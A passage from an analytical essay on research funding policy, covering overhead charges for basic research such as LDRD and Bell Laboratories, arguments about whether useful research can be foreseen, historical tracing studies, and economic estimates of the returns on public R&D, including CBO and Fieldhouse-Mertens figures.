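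How long the effect lasted is much harder to establish. Holmfeld (1978) wrote in *Dilemmas Down the Road* that the amendment, though no longer in force, had a lasting and inhibiting effect on the Defense Department's basic research. He worked for the House science committee and was well placed to know, but he gave no figures. Artificial intelligence researchers, whose main sponsor was ARPA, also often recall the amendment as the end of open-ended funding. Officials who have had to justify every project to Congress may well avoid odd-looking proposals for years, but there is rarely any record of this.

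Comparing military research budgets before and after 1969 cannot show how much the Mansfield Amendment reduced them, because some cuts were coming anyway. Forecasts from 1964, quoted in the Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Research Policy* (1965), showed the department's share of federal research spending falling from 41% in 1963 to 27% in 1970, partly because the space and health agencies were growing faster. The department had also cut $105 million from the amount it expected to commit to basic research in 1970.

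### Bell Laboratories

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system. In 1925, it and its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, founded Bell Laboratories. The local telephone companies AT&T controlled paid it a percentage of their revenue under a "licence contract". The fee was about 1% in the 1950s and 1960s and rose later. It covered legal and financial advice as well as research, so the rate for research alone was lower. Western Electric paid separately for developing the equipment it made and recovered the cost through its prices.

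Regulators let the local companies count the fee as an expense when they set telephone charges, so subscribers paid for it. Subscribers could not switch to a cheaper company that did no research. The fee still had critics, and in 1930 the US Supreme Court ruled, in a case about telephone rates in Chicago, that regulators had to find out what AT&T's services actually cost and could not just accept the percentage.

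AT&T's research managers chose the projects. Basic research took about a tenth of the laboratory's effort, and most of the rest was development for the telephone system. Researchers at the laboratory built the first transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of communication in 1948. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the faint radiation left over from the early universe while trying to explain noise in an antenna the company had built for satellite communication.

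Former employees often give the steady funding much of the credit. It surely helped, but AT&T also had advantages that a government could not copy by adopting a similar charge. The company was large enough to use a discovery in switches, cables and telephones across the country, and its scientists worked close to the engineers who had the practical problems.

The monopoly and the licence fees ended on 1 January 1984, when AT&T gave up its local companies to settle a government lawsuit. AT&T kept Bell Laboratories but now had to fund it from businesses that faced competition. The local companies set up a joint research organisation, Bellcore, but they had less reason to share it as they began to compete with each other, and they sold it in 1997.

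Basic research at Bell Laboratories continued after the fees ended. Steven Chu did his Nobel-winning work on cooling atoms with lasers there in 1985. In 1996 AT&T put most of the laboratory into a new equipment company, Lucent, whose sales collapsed after 2000. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and the merged company withdrew from basic physics in 2008.

The decision came 24 years after the break-up, so the loss of the fees cannot be the whole explanation. The telecommunications crash after 2000 did much of the damage. IBM had no such fees to lose, yet it also cut back its research in the early 1990s. But the break-up removed the protection that might have kept the laboratory going through a bad decade. Without it, a company with falling sales has to pay for physics with money that its competitors can spend on products.

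### Who defends the rate, and who asks for relevance?

| | Who paid | Rate | Who chose the research | What ended or cut the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDRD | Programmes at US national laboratories | Up to about 6% | Laboratory directors | Congress cut the ceiling for one year |
| Rothschild's surcharge | British government departments | 10% of contracts, as proposed | The contractor | Health departments returned the money by 1981 |
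| US military research before 1970 | Defense Department | No fixed rate | Military research offices | Congress demanded a direct military use |
| Bell Laboratories | Telephone companies, and so their subscribers | About 1% of revenue, including other services | AT&T's research managers | The monopoly ended |

LDRD has the strongest defenders because the weapons programmes that pay most of the charge rely on it to recruit many of their physicists. In 2015 Congress added a 5% floor to the existing ceiling on their charge, so an Energy Secretary who is short of money cannot stop funding LDRD. But the floor is a percentage, so the amount still falls when the laboratory's budget does.

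The Defense Department had a more ambitious plan in the 1960s. It expected its total spending on research, development and testing to fall by about a quarter between 1963 and 1970. Over nearly the same period it meant to raise the share going to research from 4.6% to 10.7%, much as Kaysen recommended raising the overhead rate when practical budgets shrink. This was only a forecast, and no law required it. The Defense Science Board warned that the research budget's small size was "an invitation to inattention", and a few years later Congress quickly changed the terms through section 203.

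In all four cases, payers or politicians acting for them asked for relevance. This demand did the least harm where someone other than the payer still chose the projects and a broad connection to the payer's work was enough, as with LDRD. It did more harm where the payer could refuse individual projects, as the Defense Department had to in 1970. Weinberg's warning about physics and its few large sponsors also seemed to be coming true. *The Practical Uses of Pure Research*, published in the New York Times around that time, described the physical sciences as especially vulnerable.

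A government that wanted a charge for basic research to last could copy LDRD by setting a minimum in law, collecting from many programmes and letting someone other than the payer choose the research. But a programme that cannot refuse to pay cannot signal that the research has stopped being useful, so someone has to measure the results. Nobody has done that well enough to say what the rate should be. Between 2000 and 2014, Congress moved the general LDRD ceiling from 4% to 6%, to 8%, and back to 6%, without a reliable estimate of what the research returned at any of those rates.

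## Can anyone foresee which research will prove useful?

The evidence suggests that people can often foresee which fields a practical programme will draw on, but seldom which project will matter or how it will be used. In every scheme that charged basic research to practical programmes, someone eventually asked for the research to be relevant. That request makes sense only if people can tell in advance what will be relevant. Many scientists say that nobody can, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, and that funders should therefore back good science of any kind and leave scientists free to choose their problems.

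### Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle

Michael Polanyi gave the classic version of the argument in *The Republic of Science*, where he compared scientists to a group of helpers trying to finish a very large jigsaw puzzle quickly. If each helper takes away an equal share of the pieces, few of those pieces will fit together. If each gets a copy of the whole set, the group will do a little better, but hardly more than its best member could do alone. The helpers will go fastest if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever someone fits a piece, the others can look for the next step it makes possible. A manager who decided every move would limit the group to what he could see for himself.

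Polanyi compared scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle together. In his view, scientists choose their next problem based on one another's published results, much as producers respond to prices. Nobody plans the overall result, because nobody knows in advance what it will be.

Besides this argument about how to make science advance, Polanyi made one about its uses. In January 1945 he and Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC panel what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. Neither could think of any, forty years after Einstein had published it. A few months later the first atomic bomb exploded, releasing energy in accordance with Einstein's equation. Polanyi wrote that "you can kill or mutilate the advance of science, you cannot shape it," and concluded that the practical benefits of science are even harder to predict than its discoveries.

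The story supports Polanyi's argument less than it seems to. At the end of 1938, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used Einstein's equation to work out how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases. By August 1939 Einstein had signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible bomb, and by January 1945 a huge secret programme was building one. Polanyi and Russell could not think of a use partly because the people who knew of one were not allowed to tell them. Einstein could not have foreseen the bomb in 1905, but a government doesn't have to foresee a use when the research begins, since it can add money once the use becomes apparent.

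Polanyi's other evidence came from an attempt at planning. In 1945 Britain's University Grants Committee asked the Royal Society, the national academy of science, to list subjects that universities were neglecting. Polanyi helped to draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. The Society eventually recommended seven new schools of research, including one in analytic chemistry that nobody told Polanyi's department in Manchester about. He thought universities should simply hire the best scientist they could get, as Manchester had done when it gave its physics chair in turn to specialists in spectroscopy, radioactivity, X-ray crystallography and cosmic rays. The episode is good evidence that committees can write useless lists, but weaker evidence that planning is impossible, because this committee had no money to offer and no power over the universities.

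### Popper's argument, and the step to "not steerable"

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that predicting future knowledge is logically impossible. If we could work out today what we will discover next year, we would have discovered it already. He used the argument against people, including Marxists, who claimed to know the future course of history. History depends partly on future knowledge, he argued, so nobody can predict it scientifically.

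Popper's argument that no one can know the content of a discovery before making it still allows people to know which questions researchers will probably answer. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to have nearly all of the human DNA sequence within 15 years, and they had it in 13. They could not have written out the sequence in advance, but they knew roughly what they would learn and that medical researchers would want it. Popper himself accepted that people can predict what will happen under given conditions.

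Neither Popper nor Polanyi shows that a government cannot steer research at all. An insurer can know that wooden houses burn more often than brick ones without knowing which houses will burn down this year. Suppose a health agency wants new treatments for malaria and can pay for 500 projects. If one project in 100 on the biology of the parasite eventually contributes to a treatment, and one in 5,000 in cosmology does, the agency can expect five contributions from 500 projects in parasite biology and 0.1 from 500 in cosmology. It can therefore choose parasite biology without knowing which projects will succeed.

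Likewise, someone who badly wants to see the bottom left corner of the jigsaw puzzle can put more helpers there without telling any of them which piece to try.

Nobody knows the odds very well, particularly for fields that seem unconnected to the problem. Weinberg admitted this in the 1963 article that the National Institutes of Health anthology reprints. He asked who could have guessed, when Edward Purcell and Felix Bloch discovered nuclear magnetic resonance, that chemists would use it to work out the structure of molecules. Doctors later used it to make images of the body. An agency that funded only fields with an obvious connection to chemistry or medicine might have missed it. This is a reason to spread some of the money widely, though not to divide all of it evenly.

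### Weinberg and the critics of Bush's reservoir

Weinberg thought such "bolts from the scientific blue" were exceptions. He believed that far more basic research had a visible connection to some application than his colleagues in basic science liked to admit. Plasma physics, for example, was a basic science, but anyone could see that a fusion reactor would depend on it.

High-energy physicists told Weinberg that their strange particles would in time matter to the rest of physics. Sixty years later, engineers still have hardly any use for strange particles, but people outside the field have made good use of its tools. Biologists study proteins with X-rays from machines descended from particle accelerators, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN to help physicists share information. Weinberg had mentioned such useful by-products. They may not justify the cost of the accelerators,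 because engineers could perhaps have developed some of the tools more cheaply by aiming at them directly.

Skills can also prove useful in ways nobody planned. In the National Academy of Sciences report, Harvey Brooks pointed out that nuclear physicists did much of the work on microwave radar early in the Second World War, although engineers in government laboratories had conceived the basic invention years before. The physicists had learned advanced electronics while building accelerators. Brooks doubted that any deliberate training would have prepared them as well.

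Vannevar Bush wrote in his 1945 report that "statistically it is certain that important and highly useful discoveries will result" from some basic research, although nobody can say which. Pielke and Byerly, in *Beyond Basic and Applied* (1998), objected that this treats all good science as equally likely to be useful. They described Bush's view as a reservoir model, in which scientists add knowledge to a reservoir and society later draws benefits from it. The benefits then depend on whether anyone finds and uses what they need, so adding knowledge faster may achieve little. Scientists who follow their curiosity may also produce the wrong knowledge, or produce the right knowledge too late.

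They added that Bush's own wartime experience did not fit his model, because military needs had directed the research and scientists had worked on assigned targets. Bush thought, as The New Atlantis (2020) recounts, that the wartime advances had been possible only because of basic research done before the war. Both accounts can be true, because directed research can produce results quickly when there is a stock of unused knowledge. The wartime success does not show what would happen if nobody replaced that stock.

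Pielke and Byerly wanted governments to start from national needs and ask what research would help meet them. This approach is sensible, but it requires some of the foresight that Bush thought nobody had. They themselves wrote that neither scientists nor policymakers could say which research was most likely to bring benefits, and they left the mechanism for choosing it "to be determined".

Even inventors misjudge their own work. *Ensuring the Flow of New Ideas*, part of a report to the US Congress, quotes the view that John Bardeen, one of the transistor's inventors, grossly underestimated its importance, as did most big American companies. But Bell Laboratories had a good practical reason to study semiconductors. Its managers wanted a replacement for vacuum tubes and mechanical switches, which were unreliable or slow. They picked the right field without knowing what would come of it or how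 much it would matter.

### Does free research produce more surprises?

Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, argued that applied research probably produces more surprises than research driven by scientists' curiosity, contrary to what defenders of free research usually assume. They distinguished an unexpected use, such as the laser's use of quantum physics, from an unexpected result, such as the photographic plate that Henri Becquerel found fogged by uranium. Their argument is about unexpected results, and they gave two reasons for it.

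One reason applied research can be harder to predict is that researchers have less control over their experiments. Physicists testing a theory try to shut out every other influence, so fewer unknown causes can disturb the result. They built elaborate equipment to find the Higgs boson, and few people were surprised when they found it in 2012. A doctor testing a drug can't shut out the rest of the patient's body. Researchers expected Avastin, which blocks the growth of blood vessels, to starve tumours, but clinical tests showed that it could sometimes stimulate tumour growth. They then went back to basic research to find out why.

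The other reason is that pure scientists often work within a broad theory and tend to adjust it to fit an odd result instead of looking for another explanation. Most cancer researchers, for example, believed that mutations at particular points in the DNA cause the disease. When they found tumours with large-scale disorder in their DNA, they added the idea that cancer cells are genetically unstable. Applied researchers more often use rough rules that apply only to particular cases, and so try a wider range of things. In the early 20th century, doctors had no general theory of how X-rays affect tumours and experimented with many doses, distances and schedules.

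These are good reasons to doubt the usual assumption, but they do not establish that applied research does better. Bedessem and Ruphy gave examples rather than a count, and some of those examples support the usual assumption. Barnett Rosenberg discovered the cancer drug cisplatin while studying how electric fields affect bacteria. Tight control can also reveal surprises that noise would otherwise hide. In the 1890s Lord Rayleigh noticed that nitrogen from the air was about half a per cent denser than nitrogen from chemical compounds. He could trust such a small difference only because he had measured carefully, and it led him and William Ramsay to discover argon.

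A surprise is also of little use unless someone can follow it up. Bedessem and Ruphy treated this separately, because a scientist with a practical goal may be free to change direction, while one with a purely theoretical goal may have to stick to a detailed plan. Their later article, *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), proposed that the debate should focus less on who sets the agenda and more on how to organise research flexibly. Penzias and Wilson's discovery at Bell Laboratories fits this well, because they could spend a long time tracking down a faint noise that most customers would have ignored.

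### Project Hindsight, TRACES, and Comroe and Dripps

In the 1960s American officials tried to settle the question by tracing successful inventions back to the research behind them. Three large studies reached very different conclusions.

| Study | Cases | How far back | What they counted | Share from basic research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapons systems | About 20 years | 710 events | 0.3% |
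| TRACES | 5 civilian innovations | 50 years or more | 341 events | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | No fixed limit | 529 key articles | 62% |

The Defense Department ran Project Hindsight to find out what its research spending since 1945 had contributed to its weapons. Teams of scientists and engineers compared systems such as the Minuteman missile, the C-141 transport aircraft and the Mark 46 torpedo with their predecessors, and looked for the advances, or "events", that had made the newer systems better. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in *Project Hindsight* (1967) that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Nearly all the science had been aimed at a practical need, usually a military one, and only two of the 710 events came from undirected science.

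Many university scientists were alarmed. The National Science Foundation commissioned a reply from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology, which published it in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. The team studied magnetic ferrites, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping unstable molecules so that chemists can examine them. They classed about 70% of the important events as "nonmission" research, done for knowledge without a particular application in view. They classed another 20% as mission-oriented research and 10% as development.

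In *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), the American medical researchers Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced the research behind recent advances in treating heart and lung disease. They asked doctors to vote for the most important advances, and the doctors' choices included open-heart surgery, drugs for high blood pressure and intensive care. With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps examined about 4,000 papers and picked out 529 that had been essential to these advances. Of those, 41% reported work that had no clinical aim at the time, and 62% were basic research.

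The two percentages differ because Comroe and Dripps called a paper basic if it investigated how the body, a disease or a drug works, even if its authors wanted to help patients. About two-fifths of their basic papers were related to a clinical problem. Stokes would have put these in Pasteur's cell of his table, and a health ministry could have justified paying for them without arguing that nobody can predict which research will prove useful.

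### Why the studies disagreed

Most of the disagreement between Hindsight and TRACES comes from how far back they looked. Suppose 100 pieces of research led to a radar set that entered service in 1965. Of the 60 done before 1945, 50 were basic, and of the 40 done later, 5 were. Someone who looks back only 20 years will report that 12.5% of the research was basic, and someone who looks back to the beginning will report 55%.

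The TRACES results support this explanation. Nonmission events were most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation, mostly outside Hindsight's window. Sherwin and Isenson agreed that undirected science had been immensely valuable over 50 years or more, and that the events they studied relied on older theories such as thermodynamics and quantum mechanics. They found that very little recent undirected science had contributed to the weapons.

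The choice of cases mattered too. A better torpedo mostly combines things engineers already know how to do, whereas the electron microscope depended on the discovery that electrons behave like waves. The Hindsight teams also compared each weapon with its predecessor, which left out the science that both had used. A 1973 follow-up to TRACES by the Battelle research institute included different innovations, and the nonmission share of significant events fell to about a third.

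Comroe and Dripps relied heavily on judgement to choose the essential papers. Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the exercise in *Basic Research and Health* (2003) and concluded that the original method was not reliable enough. They instead followed chains of citations from advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, and found that between 2% and 21% of the research was basic. This estimate is also open to question, because they classified papers largely by the type of journal.

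All these studies started with successes, so a funder cannot use them to estimate a project's chance of success. If 70% of the events behind five innovations were basic research, a basic research project could still have less than a 1% chance of leading to an innovation. The studies also did not test whether anyone could foresee which research would prove useful. TRACES recorded whether researchers had an application in view, but even with no application in view, physicists studying magnetic materials in the 1930s might have guessed correctly that electrical engineers would use the results.

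### Papers, grants and patents

Computers have since made it possible to trace research forwards, including research that led nowhere. In *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research* (2017), Danielle Li, Pierre Azoulay and Bhaven Sampat examined more than 365,000 grants that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007. They found that fewer than 10% led directly to a patent, but about 30% produced a paper that a later patent cited. Counting only the grant-holders' own patents would therefore miss most of the links between NIH grants and patents.

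They also found that basic grants were about as likely as applied ones to produce a paper cited in a patent. This supports Weinberg's view that nearly all of biomedical science is relevant to medicine. The data do not cover cosmology, which the NIH does not fund.

In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used 4.8 million American patents and 32 million papers from every field to measure how many citations separate patents from papers. A paper that a patent cites is one step away, a paper cited by that paper is two steps away, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once by other researchers, 80% connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents connected back to a paper. The usual distance was two to four steps. Mathematics was the furthest from patents, while subjects such as computer science were much closer. Papers that patents cited directly also tended to have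 more influence within science, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that useful research must be scientifically second-rate.

The 80% figure is weaker support for funding almost any research than it sounds, because long chains of citations connect a great many papers to patents. Suppose a patent cites 5 papers and every paper cites 30 earlier ones. If none overlap, the patent connects to 150 papers at two steps, 4,500 at three and 135,000 at four. The inventor will have read very few of these, so a link at one step is much better evidence of use than a link at four.

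Research can also be useful for something other than its original purpose. Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat found in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting* (2019) that about half of the private patents that built on NIH research into one disease were for other diseases. So the NIH can have some confidence that the research it funds will be useful to medicine, but less confidence that diabetes research, for example, will be useful for treating diabetes.

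The most recent large study of this kind, *What If NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025), came out during the dispute over President Trump's plan to cut the NIH budget by about that much. Azoulay, Matt Clancy, Li and Sampat used reviewers' old scores to identify the lower-ranked grants that the NIH would probably not have made with the smaller budget. They then examined 557 drugs that American regulators had approved since 2000. More than half had a patent that cited at least one paper from those grants.

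### What a patent citation does not show

A citation does not show that the inventor needed the research. American patent applicants must disclose earlier work they know bears on their claim, their lawyers often cite papers to be safe, and patent examiners add others. Some cited papers may only describe the disease or rule out a rival approach. If a paper had never existed, the inventor might have found the same information in another one, so the 2025 result does not mean that half of those drugs would have been lost.

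Citations also miss much of the influence of research. Engineers who rely on thermodynamics do not cite Sadi Carnot, because they learned his ideas from a textbook. They also do not cite the professor who taught them or the colleague who showed them how to use an instrument, though Brooks thought people like that were one of the main benefits of basic research. Surgeons may adopt a better procedure, and governments a better vaccination policy, without anyone filing a patent. Many patents also protect inventions that nobody sells, so a count of links is not an estimate of economic return.

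### How well do reviewers choose?

Li and Leila Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015) gives more direct evidence than these links on whether anyone could have picked the useful research beforehand. It compared reviewers' scores for more than 130,000 NIH grants with the grants' later results. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents that built on the work. This was true even among applicants with similar records, so the reviewers were not just rewarding famous names.

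The reviewers had limited foresight. In *NIH Peer Review Percentile Scores Are Poorly Predictive of Grant Productivity* (2016), Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed Li and Agha's data. Among the best-scoring fifth of proposals, where most of the hard decisions now fall, the scores barely predicted which grants would do well. Reviewers can apparently tell good proposals from weak ones more easily than they can rank the good ones. Li and Agha also had no results for the proposals that the NIH turned down, so nobody knows how many useful discoveries the reviewers missed.

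A funder can allow for this by being strict about quality and fairly relaxed about which good proposals it chooses within a field. *The False Dichotomy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recommends a similar compromise for the whole research budget. The government would award part of the money on scientific merit, without any test of near-term benefit. For the rest, it would acknowledge any apparent connection with a national need, and there usually is one for plasma physics or the biology of a parasite.

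## What has public research returned, and does basic research return more?

American public research has probably repaid its cost several times over since the Second World War. But nobody has shown that basic research returned more than applied research, or that the next dollar should go to basic research. Patent citations cannot show either because they do not measure the research's value, so economists have also tried to measure how much research adds to national income.

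### Why returns are hard to measure

The benefits come slowly. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of policies for Congress, assumed in *Preliminary Analysis of How Federal Investment in Nondefense Research and Development Affects the Economy* (2025) that the productivity gain grows for 15 years after the government spends the money and that the effects last nearly 30 years. Over that time, productivity also changes for many other reasons, such as oil prices and better schooling.

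Many of the benefits of research go to people with no connection to it, so early studies followed one technology at a time. In 1958, the economist Zvi Griliches compared the cost of research on hybrid corn with the value of the extra corn and found a gain of $7 per dollar. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, point out that such studies rarely cover failures, which pushes their estimates up. But the studies also leave out inventions like electricity, whose benefits are too widespread to add up, so nobody knows whether they overstate the typical return.

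Funders also tend to spend more on fields that look promising. After the cancer drug Gleevec succeeded, both the NIH and private companies may have spent more on the type of biology behind it. Patents in that field would then have risen along with public funding, even if the public money had achieved nothing.

National income is also an incomplete measure of the benefits. Biomedical research received 56% of federal non-defence research spending in 2024, and a drug that gives retired people five more healthy years adds little to national income.

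### Jones and Summers's calculation

Jones and Summers do not try to trace individual benefits. They compare what a whole economy spends on innovation with how fast it grows. Suppose income per person is $100 and grows at a rate *g*, entirely because of innovation, which costs a share *x* of income every year. If the country gave up innovation for good, income would stay at $100. Let *r* be the discount rate, the annual rate at which future money counts for less than money today. The present value of all future income is then

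- 100/(r − g) with innovation;
- 100/r without it.

The benefit of innovation is the difference, 100g/(r(r − g)). Spending on innovation grows along with income, so its present value is 100x/(r − g). Dividing the benefit by the cost leaves

benefit-cost ratio = g/(r·x)

For the United States, Jones and Summers use growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and R&D spending of 2.7% of income. The ratio is 0.018/(0.05 × 0.027), or 13.3, so a dollar of R&D brings $13.30 in benefits. If the country skipped R&D for one year, it would save 2.7% of that year's income but be 1.8% poorer in every later year. That loss is worth 36% of a year's income today, which is again 13.3 times the amount saved.

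The ratio depends heavily on the discount rate and on other assumptions. It is 19.0 at Britain's official discount rate of 3.5%, and 9.5 at 7%, a rate the American government has used.

| Assumption | Benefit per $1 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $13.3 |
| Benefits start after 10 years | $8.1 |
| Benefits start after 20 years | $4.9 |
| Add companies' net investment in buildings and equipment | $5.3 |
| Add all investment that gives each worker more capital | $4.0 |
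| Correct for official statistics that overstate inflation by 1.1 points a year | $21.5 |

A delay of *D* years multiplies the ratio by e^(−(*r* − *g*)*D*). Jones and Summers consider 6.5 years a reasonable average for all R&D, but basic research takes longer, perhaps 20 years. They set *r* − *g* at 5% for this step, which is more than their baseline implies. A 20-year delay then reduces the ratio to 4.9, but with *r* at 5% throughout, the ratio would be about 7.

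Other investment matters because a better microprocessor is useful only once someone builds it into a computer. If growth needs both the research and the new equipment, the cost rises from 2.7% of income to 6.7% or even 9.0%. Jones and Summers say it is difficult to get an average return below $4 even with very conservative assumptions. But the return is a little over $3 if the cost is 9.0% of income, the delay is 10 years, and companies buy the equipment only when they put the research to use.

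Some growth may also cost nothing. At a Swedish ironworks in Horndal, productivity rose for years with apparently no new investment, as workers got better at their jobs. If half of all growth came this way, every figure in the table would halve. Foreign research contributes to American growth too, but the 2.7% leaves it out. When Jones and Summers check this by treating the G7 countries as one economy, the baseline ratio rises to 17.6.

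The calculation is good evidence that innovation as a whole has been worth its cost. It is less useful to a government setting a research budget, because most American R&D is product development by companies. Clancy notes in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that the calculation cannot show whether government research returns more or less than the average.

### What happened when public funding changed?

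Because promising research tends to get more funding, the best way to measure the effect of funding is to find changes in it that had little to do with promise. Azoulay and colleagues' 2019 study of NIH research and private patents used changes that result from the NIH's rules for awarding grants. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each NIH institute then funds its applications in order of rank until its money runs out. The last application to get a grant is hardly better than the first to miss out. If a research area has ten applications close to the cutoff, it should win about five grants. An area that happens to win seven gets extra money mostly by luck.

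The lucky areas later produced more private patents. An extra $10 million from the NIH led to 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. The count includes patents that do not cite NIH work, so it accounts for companies that dropped their own research because the NIH was funding something similar. That is about $3.7 million of public money per patent. This price is hard to judge because a few patents are worth a fortune and most are worth little.

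In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied how public research funding affects the whole economy. They identified 257 large changes in the research budgets of five American agencies between 1947 and 2019, and read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each one. They excluded the 46 made in response to the state of the economy, such as the increase in NIH funding in the 2009 stimulus. Then they tracked productivity for 15 years after the remaining changes, allowing for earlier trends.

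After an increase in non-defence research, productivity hardly changed for several years, then rose slowly. An increase that raised the government's stock of research by 1% left business productivity about 0.2% higher after 15 years. State and local governments also built more schools, universities and roads after the increases, which probably accounted for part of that gain. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtracted an estimate of this part and put the annual return on the research itself at 140% to 210%. An earlier version of their paper, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gave 150% to 300%.

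A return of 171%, the preferred figure, means that keeping an extra dollar in the stock of research adds $1.71 to national income every year. But the stock loses about 16% of its value a year as knowledge goes out of date, so the government has to keep spending to maintain it. At a discount rate of 7%, the benefit per dollar spent is 1.71/(0.07 + 0.16), or $7.43.

The result depends more than is ideal on the early Cold War and the space race. When Fieldhouse and Mertens left out the late 1950s and early 1960s, the estimate became much less certain. Leaving out NASA hardly changed their main estimate but widened the margin of error. They could not establish whether defence research affected productivity. They also warn that their estimates are averages for the whole period since the Second World War and that returns may be different now.

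In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (2024), the economist Arnaud Dyèvre used data on individual companies and two sources of chance variation. Companies draw on different agencies' research, so a change in one agency's budget affects some companies more than others. Patent examiners also differ in how strict they are, so similar inventions do not all get patents. As Fieldhouse and Mertens report, he found that public research made companies more productive, and that its benefits to other companies were two to three times as large as those of private research. He attributes about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth since the Second World War to the decline in government research. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to that decline.

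Both methods find that public research raised productivity, which is encouraging because they are so different. But both rely on a model of the whole economy to turn their measurements into a share of the slowdown, so those shares are less certain than the finding itself.

### What would cuts cost?

CBO estimated in July 2025 that if Congress spent an extra $30 billion a year on non-defence research for ten years, national income would be 0.1% higher in 2035 and 0.8% higher in 2055. That would be an increase of about a third over the $88 billion Congress spent in 2024. CBO expected a cut of the same size to have roughly the opposite effect.

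The cuts President Trump proposed for the NIH and the National Science Foundation in his 2026 budget come to a little over $21 billion a year, based on the agencies' 2024 research spending. If Congress had accepted the cuts and kept them for ten years, national income in 2055 would have been about 0.6% lower, scaling proportionally from CBO's figures. Hardly any of the loss would have appeared while the president and most members of Congress were still in office.

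Most of the delay comes from the research itself, but some comes from the spending. CBO expects agencies to spend about three-quarters of each year's money within two years and to take up to seven years to spend the rest. It also expects each extra federal dollar to lead companies and other private funders to spend another 25 cents on R&D, so a cut would reduce private research as well. Terence Kealey described the opposite effect, in which public funding crowds out private funding.

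Research might eventually pay for itself through taxes. CBO estimates that if the government borrowed the extra $300 billion, deficits would be $303 billion larger over the first ten years but 1.1% smaller in total over 30 years.

CBO's figures imply a benefit of $7.60 per dollar, almost the same as Fieldhouse and Mertens's $7.43. But CBO based its estimate partly on their study, so the match is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. As recently as 2018, CBO wrote that studies of research and growth had produced widely varying results, and that economists had not settled how long the effects took or how companies responded.

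CBO has since tried to check its work. In *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (2026), Campbell, Nelson and colleagues describe two methods. One treats research as a "black box" and links the total stock of research directly to productivity. The other starts with what the money buys, 54% of which is people's work, and is used to estimate how many extra researchers the money would train or attract from other jobs and how much they would add to the economy. The second method should be better at showing whether a sudden increase in funding would produce more research or mainly higher salaries.

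### Does basic research return more than applied research?

None of these estimates separates basic research from applied. Jones and Summers say that the two probably have different returns but do not estimate them. Fieldhouse and Mertens argue indirectly that basic research may return more. They calculate that private research returns about 56% a year, compared with 171% for public research. They suggest that one reason may be that basic research gets 34 cents of every federal non-defence research dollar but only 6 cents of every private one.

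The share of basic research is unlikely to explain the entire gap, because basic research would then have to return about 440% a year and all other research about 30%. Public and private research also differ in other ways. For example, federal agencies have offices whose job is to pass results on to industry, while companies often try to keep theirs secret.

*Back to Basics* (2020), by Ufuk Akcigit, Douglas Hanley and Nicolas Serrano-Velarde, fits a model of the economy to data on French companies. In the model, an applied project improves a particular product, while a basic discovery may be useful in several industries. A company can profit from the discovery only in the industries where it operates, as Richard Nelson had argued in 1959, so companies do too little basic research.

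They find that subsidizing all research at the same rate can make the imbalance worse. If companies spend $94 million on applied research and $6 million on basic, a 10% subsidy gives $9.4 million to applied research and $0.6 million to basic, even though basic research is what companies mainly neglect. In the model, supporting basic research directly, including in public laboratories, works better.

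This is a good reason for governments not to rely on a general tax credit for R&D. But the result depends on how far discoveries spread between industries, which is hard to measure. Companies' basic research is also mostly in chemistry and computing, so a model of it is a poor guide to the value of the purest research, such as cosmology.

Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, studied what companies take from public research. They distinguished among the published knowledge, trained scientists and university inventions it produces. Promising research attracts funding, so to isolate the effect of the funding itself, they used changes in agency budgets that came from the party politics of the congressional subcommittees in charge of them.

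Established companies hardly responded to published knowledge on its own. Trained scientists led them to do more research and produce more inventions. University inventions had the opposite effect, perhaps because start-ups used them to compete with the established companies.

If this is right, the main benefit of basic research to established companies comes through people, as Harvey Brooks and Alvin Weinberg suggested in the 1960s. The number and quality of the scientists it trains would then be a better guide to its value than the number of papers. But a fall in companies' own research is not necessarily a loss to the country, because a start-up that sells a university invention benefits its customers too. Published knowledge may also matter more in medicine than elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues traced private patents to NIH research through the papers the patents cited, and drug companies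 have good reason to read those papers closely.

### The average return and the next dollar

Even a reliable estimate of the average return on basic research, which is the total benefit divided by the total cost, would not show where the next dollar should go. The marginal return, which is what one more dollar would bring, can be much lower.

Suppose a country has spent $1 billion on each of three basic research programmes, which returned $20 billion, $6 billion and $1 billion. The average return is $9 per dollar, compared with $4 for its applied research. If the best remaining basic proposal would return $1 per dollar and the best remaining applied one $3, the next billion should still go to applied research.

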